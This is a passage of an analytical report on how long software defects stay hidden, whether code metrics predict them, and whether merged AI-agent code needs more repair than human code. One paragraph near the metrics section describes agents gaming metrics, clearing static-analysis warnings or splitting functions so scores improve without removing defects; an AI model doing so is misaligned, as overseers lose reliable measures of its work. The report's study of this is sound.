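The measurements look less contradictory once each is set beside its start and end points.

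| Study | Defects | Counted from | Counted to | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | security bugs | introduction | fix | median 438 days |
| Keller and colleagues | fuzzer-found bugs | commit traced by SZZ | fix | median 324 days |
| Ding and Le Goues | fuzzer-found bugs | first version known to crash | bug report | median 5 days |
| Bursey and colleagues | fuzzer-found kernel bugs | introduction, or syzbot's start if later | discovery | mean 405 days |
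| Sohn and colleagues | planted faults that tests later exposed | planting | first failing test | median 243 days |

In Callaghan and colleagues' data, many faults lasted less than a day. Among those that lasted longer, the most common lifetimes were between 256 and 512 days in the Java projects and between 128 and 256 days in the Python projects. No single average describes this distribution well.

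If every fault had the same chance of discovery each day, the number remaining would fall exponentially. Callaghan and colleagues fitted an exponential curve and found that it predicts too few long-lived faults, as one would expect if some faults are harder to trigger than others. Some cause a failure the first time anyone runs the code, while others cause one only under rare conditions, such as when the clocks change. After a few weeks, most of the easily triggered faults are gone and the rest are hard to trigger, so a second month without failures is weak evidence that a change is sound.

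### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, much of Microsoft 365, including email, stopped working. In its preliminary account, reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft blamed a fault in an update to the gateway servers that carry traffic to its services. The update had been in use worldwide since July. Under certain loads, it caused lock contention, in which parts of a program delay each other by competing for the same resource, and the affected servers ran out of processing power and memory.

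Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the contention is less severe. The tests passed, and the update ran without trouble for over three months.

According to Microsoft's final incident report (2026), dated 20 November, three conditions then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways used for email, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft describes this combination as within normal operating limits and harmless without the defect. The preliminary account had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue from the day before. As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to healthy servers and overloaded them too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

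The fault had been in service for 104 to 134 days, depending on which day in July the update shipped. Like the parking fault, it would have had no recorded failures six weeks after release.

The fault's age also made it harder to repair. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whom Constantin quotes, said the company's usual rollback methods could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update instead, and the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort applies best to recent changes, before other work builds on them.

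*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff, a software architect, attributes the outage to code that people had written, reviewed and tested in the traditional way, and worries about what will happen when agents add code faster than anyone can read it. The outage is good evidence that a fault can pass tests and stay dormant for months, but not that agents produce more such faults than people do.

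### Only discovered defects have a latency

All these distributions leave out defects that nobody has found. They also leave out defects that a rewrite of the code removed before anyone noticed them, as happened to almost half of the planted faults. The bugs that Bursey and colleagues analysed show how strongly the first omission affects recent code. The table groups some of these bugs by the year they entered the kernel, and separates those that syzbot found that same year from those it found later, up to the end of 2022.

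| Introduced in | Found in the same year | Found later | Share found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57 | 38 | 40% |
| 2019 | 53 | 36 | 40% |
| 2020 | 63 | 22 | 26% |
| 2021 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| 2022 | 40 | none yet | not yet known |

By the end of 2018, 57 of the bugs introduced that year had been found, all in under twelve months. Another 38 were found over the next four years, so the first count had missed 40% of the 2018 bugs known by 2022. The 40 known bugs introduced in 2022 appear just as short-lived, because any that take longer to find could not be in the data yet.

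Search effort also distorts latency figures, in either direction. Suppose ten defects enter a program on the same day. Users find five of them, after one, two, three, four and five months, so the average latency is three months. Two years after the defects entered, the team buys a better tool and finds the other five at once. The average rises to 13.5 months, even though the program has become safer. If the team had used that tool from the start, it might have found all ten in the first month, and the average would have been a month or less.

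Similarly, as the fuzzer syzbot improved, the average time it had been unable to find its bugs generally rose, because it began to detect faults that it couldn't have reached for years. AI systems that search for old bugs could also raise the average recorded time that defects stay hidden.

A falling number of discoveries is just as easy to misread, because it doesn't necessarily mean that the code is improving. Keller and colleagues found that the rate of new bug reports declined over time in 94.6% of projects that used OSS-Fuzz, but the share fell to 51.9% when they excluded bugs that were older than the fuzzing. Much of the apparent improvement had come from working through a backlog of old bugs.

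Comparisons between agents and people have the same problem. A company that searches its agents' code every night, but not its older human-written code, will record shorter latencies for the agents' defects. A team can't treat short latencies as good news unless it also knows how many defects it has yet to find.

The distributions in this section all come from code written before coding agents were in wide use. Xia and Miller followed agent code for a year, but they measured when lines were changed, not when defects were discovered. A year is also too short to observe the longest-lived defects, since 41% of the bugs in Keller and colleagues' data lasted longer than that. Agent code merged in May 2025, when Xia and Miller's data begin, was about 19 months old in December 2026, so no one could have measured a two-year latency in it by then.

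Long-hidden defects may take a different amount of time to surface in agent-written code than in human-written code. In the mutant study, among mutants exposed within a year, the median took 51 days and 56 project revisions to surface. If old faults surface mainly because somebody changes the code or tests around them, they may surface sooner in a project where agents merge hundreds of changes a week. Faults triggered by a peak in traffic or by the clocks going back will take as long to surface as they did before.

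## Can code metrics warn of defects before they appear?

Some metrics can identify the parts of a program where defects are likely, but almost all the evidence comes from human-written code. A team that merges agent code unread needs a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the failure rate does, because it can't wait a year to learn how many defects it accepted. Code metrics are the obvious candidates because a computer can calculate them on the day of the merge. Researchers have calculated them for hundreds of thousands of AI-written changes, but mostly haven't checked whether the changes with bad scores later failed.

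### Six metrics on ten lines of code

The job that collects the parking app's fees might look like this:

```python
def collect_fees(customers, now):
    total = 0
    for customer in customers:
        if customer.active and not customer.exempt:
            hours = hours_between(customer.last_payment, now)
            if hours >= 24:
                charge(customer, DAILY_FEE)
                customer.last_payment = now
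                total = total + DAILY_FEE
    return total
```

The function goes through the customers one at a time, skips any who are inactive or exempt, and applies the 24-hour rule to the rest. The fault is on the sixth line.

**Cyclomatic complexity** is the number of independent routes through a piece of code. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) represents each program as a graph, with a node for every block of statements and an edge for every possible step between blocks. A single function's complexity is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus two. In practice, programmers count the conditions and add one. Here the loop counts as one condition, the active and exempt checks as two, and the 24-hour check as one, so the complexity is 5. McCabe recommended a limit of about 10. He thought limiting length was not enough, because a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive "if"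 statements can have 33.5 million paths.

**Cognitive complexity** is meant to score how hard code is to follow. It adds one point for each loop or condition and one for each run of "and" or "or". A nested loop or condition gets a further point for each level of nesting. The compiler project LLVM also documents these rules for its own checker. The loop here scores 1, the first "if" 2, the "and" 1 and the inner "if" 3, for a total of 7. Merging the two "if" lines into one three-part condition would lower the cognitive score to 4 but leave the cyclomatic score at 5. SonarSource, which makes the widely used static analysis tool SonarQube, has published a similar example, a short function with nested loops that scores 4 on the cyclomatic measure and 7 on the cognitive one.

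**Churn** is the amount of code that changes over a period. If a developer renamed the variable "hours", two of the ten lines would change, which is a relative churn of 20%.

**Duplication** is the share of lines that repeat other lines. SonarQube usually counts code as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 symbols in a row match (He, Miller and colleagues, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, 2025). If the agent had pasted only the two lines of the 24-hour rule into three files, SonarQube would report no duplication.

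**Warning density** is the number of static-analysis warnings per line. A tool that checks for unexplained numbers would flag the 24, giving one warning in ten lines, or 100 per thousand. A programmer could clear the warning without fixing the fault by replacing the number with a constant called HOURS_PER_DAY.

The **Maintainability Index** combines several measures into one score, with higher values meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain:

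171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(L)

C is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is the Halstead volume, which is the number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. By one way of counting, the function has 51 symbols, 26 of them different, so V is about 240. The function loses 28.5 points for volume and 37.3 for lines, which are both measures of size, and only 1.2 for complexity, leaving a score of about 104.

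None of these scores detects the fault. A programmer could correct it by comparing calendar dates instead of hours, without changing either complexity score. At best, a metric gives a statistical warning that code of this kind fails more often than other code.

### Metrics and later defects in human-written code

McCabe's own evidence was anecdotal. Members of a graphics project gave him 24 Fortran routines, chosen because they were troublesome, and some had complexities above 50. The members' ranking of the routines by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity.

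In a later and much larger study at Microsoft, *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006) found that complexity correlated with defects after release in five of the company's systems. However, no single set of complexity metrics was the best predictor in all five, so a team can't assume that a threshold that worked elsewhere will work for its own code.

The evidence for churn is stronger. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) studied 2,465 components of Windows Server 2003, totaling about 45 million lines of code. They compared how much each component changed between the original release and the first service pack with its defects per thousand lines in the service pack. Absolute measures, such as the number of lines changed, explained only about 5% of the variation in defect density. Relative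 measures did far better. The share of a component's lines that developers had added or changed had a rank correlation of 0.88 with defect density (1 would mean identical rankings), and the share of its files that had changed had a correlation of 0.87. Together, the relative measures separated fault-prone components from the others with 89% accuracy.

Some of that 0.88 may come from dividing both quantities by the component's total lines, which gives a small component with an ordinary number of changes and defects a high value on both. A service pack also consists largely of repairs, so high churn partly identifies components that people already knew were faulty. Churn can still help predict defects, but reducing it wouldn't necessarily reduce them.

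The timing of changes may be even more informative than their amount. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues studied Windows Vista, looking for periods in which developers changed the same code again and again. These bursts predicted defect-prone components better than complexity, total churn or the structure of the organisation did. Precision (the share of flagged components that were defect-prone) and recall (the share of defect-prone components that were flagged) were both well above 90%.

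This result may not carry over to agents. People who rewrite the same file five times in a week may have misunderstood the problem, but an agent may routinely rewrite a file five times in ten minutes. If it then submits only the final version, the project's history will show a single change. A team that wanted to use bursts as a warning would need to keep the agent's working records as well as its commits.

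### Is it only size?

Critics have long objected that many metrics mostly measure code size. Longer code has more decisions, more warnings and more places for a defect, so a complexity score may predict defects only because it rises with the number of lines. The Maintainability Index calculation above shows how strongly size can dominate a score meant to measure maintainability.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) compared SonarQube results before and after 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs that agents wrote for Python projects. PRs from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, added an average of 8.3 issues, compared with 0.5 for Codex, but a single PR accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Per changed line, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median remained higher.

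In systems that agents build from scratch, the link with size seems closer still. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) found that the volume of code predicted structural problems almost perfectly. They present this as a law about declining quality, but it also implies that counting the problems adds little to counting the lines. They also found that programs that ran correctly were as likely to have structural flaws as programs that didn't.

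Dividing by size can mislead too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted the commits that touched each merged PR's most-changed file in the next 90 days, then divided by the number of lines changed in the whole PR. Claude Code had the lowest churn by this measure, with a median of 0.5 per hundred lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. But the median Claude Code PR had 495 changed lines, and the median human PR had 52. At those sizes, a single later commit counts as 0.2 per hundred lines for Claude Code and 1.9 for humans. Because the count covers only one file however large the PR is, large PRs get low scores almost automatically. Comparing PRs of similar size, or including size in the model as a separate variable, would be better.

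### What 302,600 AI-written commits left behind

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) provide by far the largest body of evidence on warnings in AI-written code. They searched GitHub projects with at least 100 stars for commits whose metadata named an AI tool, and found 302,600 in 6,299 repositories. The tools were GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. Some commits came from autonomous agents, and others from people who credited an assistant as co-author.

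For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the changed files as they stood just before and just after it. They counted an issue as introduced if it was absent before, present after, and on a line the commit changed. They covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and left out tests and documentation.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
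| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

Code smells are signs of poor structure or style, such as an unused variable, that don't in themselves make a program fail. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Overall, about 9% of commits introduced issues, with an average of 17.5 per affected commit. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 86% to be real.

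The correctness warnings are the most relevant to latent defects. About 82% of them concerned a name that the code used but never defined, which usually crashes the program when it reaches that line. Such a warning identifies an existing defect more than it predicts a future one. In one case, Devin added a call to Firecrawl, a tool for extracting web content, that used an undefined variable named "cache". The maintainers took 42 days to fix it, though a static analysis tool could have flagged the line on the first day.

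AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced, but they introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed. The net gain on smells is doubtful because a new issue counted only if it was on a changed line, while an old issue counted as fixed whenever it disappeared from the file. The gain is 1.6% of the smells introduced, so a small bias from this difference could account for all of it.

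### Why 22.7% is hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues then checked which issues remained in each project's latest revision. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% survived. They measured this share on a single date, so it combines issues that people had more than nine months to remove with others that were only days old.

Suppose half of the remaining issues in each of two projects disappear every three months. One project introduced 180 issues six months ago and 20 today, and the other introduced 20 six months ago and 180 today. The first now has 65 of its 200 issues left (33%), and the second has 185 (93%). The second seems far worse at removing issues, although both remove them at the same rate. More than half of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were less than three months old.

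They also report survival by age, which helps, though the result is odd.

| Time since the issue was introduced | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If these were the same issues at successive ages, the share still present could only fall. Since it rises and falls, the groups must differ in something besides age, such as the projects or tools involved. Surprisingly, 79% of the newest issues had already gone. Maintainers may have fixed them quickly, but an issue also counts as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote its file. The researchers also collected commits from every branch of each project, so issues on an abandoned branch would be missing from the latest main code even though nobody fixed them.

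The overall survival rate of 22.7% may understate how long a typical commit's issues last. The precision, recall and accuracy reported for the researchers' manual check of 99 issues together imply that 48 had survived, about twice the overall rate. Those 99 issues came from a small set of commits that the researchers had already verified, so they may not represent the whole. A few very large commits whose issues soon disappeared could also have pulled the overall rate down. A survival analysis that followed each issue from its own start date, and treated the survivors as right-censored, would give a clearer answer.

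Liu and colleagues had no human baseline because, they explain, people often use AI without leaving a trace, so they could not assemble a reliable set of purely human commits. This is a fair reason, but without a baseline, their data can't show whether 22.7% is high or low. Their data still support the conclusion that AI-written code can carry lasting maintenance costs. Their stronger claim, that AI changes how technical debt enters and remains in software, would need a comparison with human commits.

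Kraishan compares agents with humans, using a simpler search for eight kinds of risky security pattern in 8,933 PRs. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human ones, so agent code was slightly cleaner overall on this narrow measure. Rates among the agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose PRs were much larger.

### Before and after adopting an agent

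Another way to get a baseline is to track projects as they start using an agent. He et al. did this for 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. (Some descriptions, based on an earlier version of the study, say 807.) They dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file.

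The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of comparing their levels. If warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the Cursor projects and from 100 to 120 in the matched projects, the method would attribute the additional 30 to Cursor. This is valid only if warnings would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Cursor. The researchers tested for differences between the groups before adoption and found no significant ones.

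Projects added roughly three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. The quality measures stayed worse, with static-analysis warnings up 30% on average and cognitive complexity up 42%. The 7% rise in duplication was not statistically significant.

To see how much of this increase came from growth in the code, He and colleagues fitted a second model that separates changes in size, speed and quality, which affect each other from month to month. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. The first model also controlled for lines of code, so the results depend on how one adjusts for size. The results suggest that most of the additional warnings came with the additional code, but that some of the additional complexity did not.

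The second model also comes closest to showing that a metric can give early warning, though of slower work instead of defects. Projects added fewer lines of code in the month after complexity rose. The paper reports a 64.5% drop when complexity doubles, but its published coefficient implies about 39%. Either drop would be serious. However, developers may have added fewer lines because they had lost interest or were tidying up, which the researchers can't fully rule out.

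*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis with agents that open their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

| Change after adoption | No earlier AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
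| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Duplication | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

The projects in the right-hand column did not add code any faster, yet their complexity rose by 43%, which is evidence against the view that complexity only tracks size. However, two months before these projects adopted an agent, their complexity was already significantly higher than the model predicted, so something else, perhaps the AI editor, may have started the rise. The comparison group for these projects was also small, at 73 repositories.

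Both studies stop at the metrics. Neither checks whether the projects that became more complex also had more failures.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out the hypotheses and methods for a study of debt over a longer period. It is a registered report, published before the results exist. The researchers will take issues that developers resolved before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and have agents write their own solutions. They will then use static analysis to measure how much debt each version adds. To estimate the effect across releases, they will add up the differences between the agent's fixes and the human fixes and apply them to the project's recorded history. If an agent's fixes added two more code smells than the human ones in each release, the agent's version would have 20 more smells after ten releases.

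The design pairs every agent change with a human change for the same task, a comparison Liu and colleagues lacked. But it assumes that debt adds up from one change to the next. The agent will always start from code that people wrote, so it will never have to work around its own earlier shortcuts. The researchers call the result a first approximation. The agents may also have seen the original fixes in their training data, since the projects are public. Because the study concentrates on 110 maintainability metrics, it won't show whether any of them predict defects.

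### Duplication that text matching misses

Both He and colleagues and the follow-up study found little change in duplication, which seems to contradict the common complaint that agents duplicate code. But SonarQube detects duplication by matching text, so it misses duplicates when an agent rewrites an existing function in different words.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to detect such rewrites. They used a language model to turn every function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared each new function with those already in the project. A PR's redundancy score is the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing one. In 617 PRs to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents, the average score was 0.287 for agents' PRs and 0.153 for humans'. Traditional metrics such as cyclomatic complexity barely differed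 between the two groups.

This is a plausible sign that agents overlook code they could reuse, but it comes from one repository. The score records the worst function in each PR, so a PR with many new functions has more chances of a high score. The researchers did not adjust for this. Also, similar functions are not always duplicates.

The researchers also analysed the emotional tone of review comments on a larger set of 3,858 PRs. Reviewers were more often neutral or joyful about agents' PRs and less often angry or disgusted. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so duplication builds up unnoticed. They didn't check whether reviewers were more positive about the redundant PRs in particular, so this explanation is untested. Reviewers may also just see no point in getting angry with a machine. The study does establish that a positive review is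 poor evidence that a change is clean.

The best-known claims about churn and duplication come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code changes and so has a commercial interest in the findings. It also has access to a great deal of private code that academics rarely see. *Coding on Copilot*, its 2024 report by Harding and Kloster, argued that code churn was rising as AI assistants spread, and a later report made a similar argument about copied code. These reports mainly compare one year with another instead of AI-written lines with human ones, so hiring, layoffs or a change in the mix of customers could produce the same trends. GitClear also defines churn as changes to a line within about two weeks of when it was written, which includes routine polishing of recent work and misses fixes for faults that surface months later.

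Kraishan found that no agent's PRs needed more follow-up commits per line than human PRs within 90 days, and disputes the prediction that AI would cause a sharp increase in code churn. The finding is useful counter-evidence, but dividing follow-up commits by PR size favours agents that open large PRs.

### Which metrics are worth watching?

Relative churn and bursts of change have the best records as leading indicators, but both Microsoft studies examined code written by people. A team can already use churn to decide which agent-written components a person should read first, as long as it doesn't assume the old thresholds apply. A few static-analysis rules, especially those for undefined names and wrong numbers of arguments, are worth acting on immediately because they often identify real faults. Total warning counts are much less useful, since nearly nine in ten of the issues in Liu and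 colleagues' data were code smells.

Rising complexity, adjusted for code size, is a reasonable warning of slower and riskier changes. Redundancy scores might also become a reasonable warning if they hold up in other projects. The Maintainability Index adds little to a line count. Newer scores for structural erosion and verbosity come from benchmarks in which agents extend existing code. In those benchmarks, static metrics have not so far explained which later tasks went wrong.

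Agents can also learn to satisfy a metric. An agent that runs the static analysis tool before submitting its work can clear every warning, and it can bring a function under McCabe's limit of 10 by splitting it in two. These changes can improve the scores even if they remove no defects. A team that shows its agents one set of metrics should keep a different set for monitoring.

Even a good metric would miss most defects if it flagged only a few changes. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, 40 of which contain a latent defect, and a metric flags 100 of them. If flagged changes are about twice as likely as the others to be defective, about 7 of the defects will be in the flagged group and 33 in the rest. Reading the flagged changes first would make sense, but if reviewers skipped the other 900, they would miss more than 80% of the defects.

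Nobody knows whether the real ratio for agent code is one, two or five. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, which introduced a widely used collection of agent pull requests, called for research to go beyond static complexity and measure defect density and bug-fix effort. A proper test would record every metric when a change is merged, follow agent and human changes in the same projects for at least a year, and trace each defect to its origin. It would then check whether each metric improves defect predictions for new changes when added to a model that already includes size and earlier defects.

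A first test could use Kraishan's data, which cover both risky patterns and 90-day reverts. Kraishan did not check whether PRs with the patterns were reverted more often. The totals for each agent don't suggest a simple link. Claude Code had the highest rate of risky patterns, yet maintainers reverted its PRs about as often as human ones. Devin's density of these patterns was close to the human level, but maintainers reverted its PRs most often.

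A longer study would also need to stop developers from searching flagged code harder than the rest, because the extra defects they found there would make the metric look better than it is. The researchers could hide the scores until the study ends, or use a blind audit like the one suggested for a trial of code review.

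## Does merged agent code need more repair than human code?

Merged agent code probably needs somewhat more repair than human code, but the studies disagree. Two of the four main studies found that agent code needed repair at roughly one and a half times the rate of human code in the same projects. The other two did not find that agent code needed more repair overall, and one of them counted fewer bug fixes in files that agents had created.

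Agents from 2025 and early 2026 wrote most of this code. Three of the studies cover only changes made before August 2025, and the fourth ends in May 2026. The same products now use newer models, so these results don't measure how often code from today's agents needs repair.

### Following a line after the merge

Xia and Miller, whose result on skipping review appeared earlier, ran the most detailed of the four studies. They began with 2,860 public projects that had at least ten stars and PRs from both agents and people. They dropped most of these because they had too little sustained agent activity, and 17 more because they were too large to analyse. The remaining 182 are active projects that use agents regularly, though people still wrote most of the commits.

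Their method has four steps. Applied to the line in the parking app that checks whether 24 hours have passed, it would work like this:

1. Attribute the commit. The researchers search the author's name, email address and signature for known agents. If the commit of 7 April names an agent as co-author, every line it added counts as agent code.
2. Follow each added line. They replay the later commits in order and update the line's position whenever code above it grows or shrinks. They then check the result with Git's record of which commit last changed each line.
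3. Date the first change. The repair of 16 November rewrites the line 223 days after the merge.
4. Classify the reason. A set of rules gives points to each possible purpose according to the types of file changed, a prefix such as "fix:" and other words in the commit's title. If the points are tied or too low, a language model decides.

Unsigned agent commits and chatbot code pasted in by developers count as human, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand and agreed with the classifier almost perfectly. But even a correctly labelled bug fix can change lines that had nothing wrong with them, which is also a problem with SZZ.

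### Ten lines over 90 days

An invented dataset of ten lines is enough to show how the statistics work.

| Line | Author | Days observed | How observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | agent | 10 | bug fix |
| A2 | agent | 30 | new feature |
| A3 | agent | 40 | study ended, line unchanged |
| A4 | agent | 60 | bug fix |
| A5 | agent | 90 | study ended, line unchanged |
| H1 | human | 20 | new feature |
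| H2 | human | 50 | bug fix |
| H3 | human | 70 | new feature |
| H4 | human | 90 | study ended, line unchanged |
| H5 | human | 90 | study ended, line unchanged |

A **Kaplan-Meier curve** shows the share of lines still unchanged at each age. One of the five agent lines changes on day 10, which leaves 80%. One of the remaining four changes on day 30, which leaves 80% × 3/4, or 60%. A3 drops out on day 40 because it was merged only 40 days before the study ended. The curve stays at 60%, but only two agent lines remain under observation. When one of them changes on day 60, the curve falls by half, to 30%. Counting A3 as unchanged for the full 90 days would give 40% instead. The human curve ends at 40%.

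**Cox regression** summarises the difference between the groups as a hazard ratio. It lets the rate of change rise or fall with age, as long as the ratio between the two groups stays the same. Call that ratio h. On day 10, five agent lines and five human lines could have changed, and the probability that A1 would be the one is h/(5h + 5). On day 20, four agent lines and five human lines were left, and the probability for H1 is 1/(4h + 5). Multiplying the probabilities for all six changes gives:

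h/(5h + 5) × 1/(4h + 5) × h/(4h + 4) × 1/(2h + 4) × h/(2h + 3) × 1/(h + 3)

This product is largest when h is about 1.5, so 1.5 is the estimate. With so few changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 8.

Xia and Miller adjust for real projects by stratifying by project, which means they compare each line only with lines from the same project. They also cluster by project when they calculate confidence intervals, because a single commit can rewrite 500 lines, and those are not 500 independent pieces of evidence.

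**Competing risks** arise because a line can change for several reasons, and the first change rules out the others. After the new feature replaced A2 on day 30, nobody could fix a bug in it. The share of agent lines that a bug fix changed is 50%, the sum of 20% on day 10 and half of the 60% still unchanged on day 60. The human figure is 20%. Treating A2 as if tracking of it had simply stopped on day 30 would raise the agent figure to 60%, because A2 would be counted as a line that could still have needed a fix.

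By day 90, 70% of the agent lines and 60% of the human lines had changed. Bug fixes accounted for 50 of the 70 percentage points in the agent code, but only 20 of the 60 in the human code. A Cox regression that counts only bug fixes gives a hazard ratio of about 2.9, compared with 1.5 for all changes.

### More fixes without more changes

Xia and Miller found a milder version of the same pattern.

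| Reason the line changed | Hazard ratio, agent to human (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Any correction | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.20 (0.82 to 1.75) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57 to 3.54) |

Overall, agent lines did not change significantly sooner than human lines, but bug fixes changed them at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

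The overall rate could stay level because other kinds of change were rarer in agent code. Fine-Gray regression, which compares the cumulative shares directly, gave a ratio of 0.48 for changes to style and formatting and 0.28 for merges, releases and version updates. The ratio for corrections was 1.46, close to the Cox estimate.

About 76% of agent lines were still unchanged at the end of the study, compared with 66% of human lines. However, the agent lines were younger on average, so they had less time to change. The raw figures also combine projects that constantly rewrite their code with projects that seldom do.

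The 49% corrective result is uncertain. Its confidence interval begins just above 1, and it would not remain statistically significant after a strict adjustment for the five broad classes of maintenance that Xia and Miller tested. The result may also depend on how researchers label commits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the same design to other data and got estimates on opposite sides of 1 from two labelling methods.

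The agent curve for bug fixes rises above the human one almost immediately after the merge, and the two then run roughly parallel, so most of the excess seems to consist of faults that somebody found within weeks. Xia and Miller tested whether the ratio changed after 21 days and found no significant difference. These results don't show how many faults in the agent lines take longer to surface, because the study followed no line for much more than a year and most of the agent lines for less.

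The hazard ratios also varied greatly between projects. Xia and Miller attribute practically all of this variation to real differences rather than chance. They probably overstate the share that is real, because their single-project models treat every line as independent. If one commit rewrites 500 lines, such a model counts 500 separate events, which makes the estimate for that project look far more precise than it is.

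### Warnings and the following month

Fix rates depend on somebody noticing a fault, but a scanner can apply the same checks to agent and human code. Xia and Miller ran two scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Semgrep searches source code for insecure patterns, and OSV-Scanner checks a project's third-party packages against a list of known vulnerabilities. Per changed line of source code, agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings as human commits and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Per changed line of dependency files, they introduced 1.10 times as many vulnerable-package findings and 1.15 times as many severe ones. The confidence intervals for all four ratios exclude 1.

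These ratios are some of the better evidence that the difference lies in the code rather than in how closely people examine it. But they cover only security problems that a rule can describe, and scanners raise false alarms. They also conflict with Kraishan's simpler pattern search, which found agent PRs less likely than human ones to contain a risky pattern.

Xia and Miller then compared, for each project and month, the share of the code that agents had written with the share of the next month's commits that were corrective. For each increase of ten percentage points in the agents' share, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. That would raise a project's share of corrective commits from 20% to about 21.3%, for example. For commits made by humans alone, the odds were about 9% higher, so agents were not doing all of the extra repair work.

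The one-month delay makes it less likely that the fixes caused the growth in agent code, but something else could still have caused both. Agent code tends to accumulate, and the model has no stated control for the calendar month, so anything else that made fixes more common over the year would look like an effect of agents. For example, a project might have gained users who reported more bugs. The total also counts corrective commits to any code, including fixes for bugs in old human code that agents helped people find.

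### Was the change really reverted?

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days each and found that no agent's PRs needed more later commits per line than human PRs. This result doesn't depend entirely on dividing by PR size. Without that adjustment, files that Copilot had changed received fewer later commits than files that people had changed, and files that Codex had changed received only marginally more.

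Kraishan's result conflicts less with Xia and Miller's than it seems to. Kraishan counted commits of every kind, and Xia and Miller also found no significant difference when they counted changes of every kind. The revert rate is the closest thing to a count of repairs in Kraishan's data.

| Author | Merged PRs | Flagged as reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans (95% confidence interval) |
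|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Kraishan counted more than one in nine human PRs as reverted, but that figure doesn't show how often maintainers undid the changes in those PRs. For each PR, Kraishan looked up the later commits to its most-changed file and flagged any whose message looked like a revert, so the flagged commit could have undone somebody else's work. For example, if an agent edits a settings file on 1 June, a developer adds an option to the same file on 10 June, and the team reverts that option two days later, the agent's PR counts as reverted.

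The measure therefore rises with the number of commits to a file. Suppose 1% of all commits are reverts. A file that receives five commits in 90 days has about a 5% chance of at least one revert, and a file that receives 40 has about a 33% chance. If people assign an agent to busy files, its work will seem to be reverted more often even if it is no worse.

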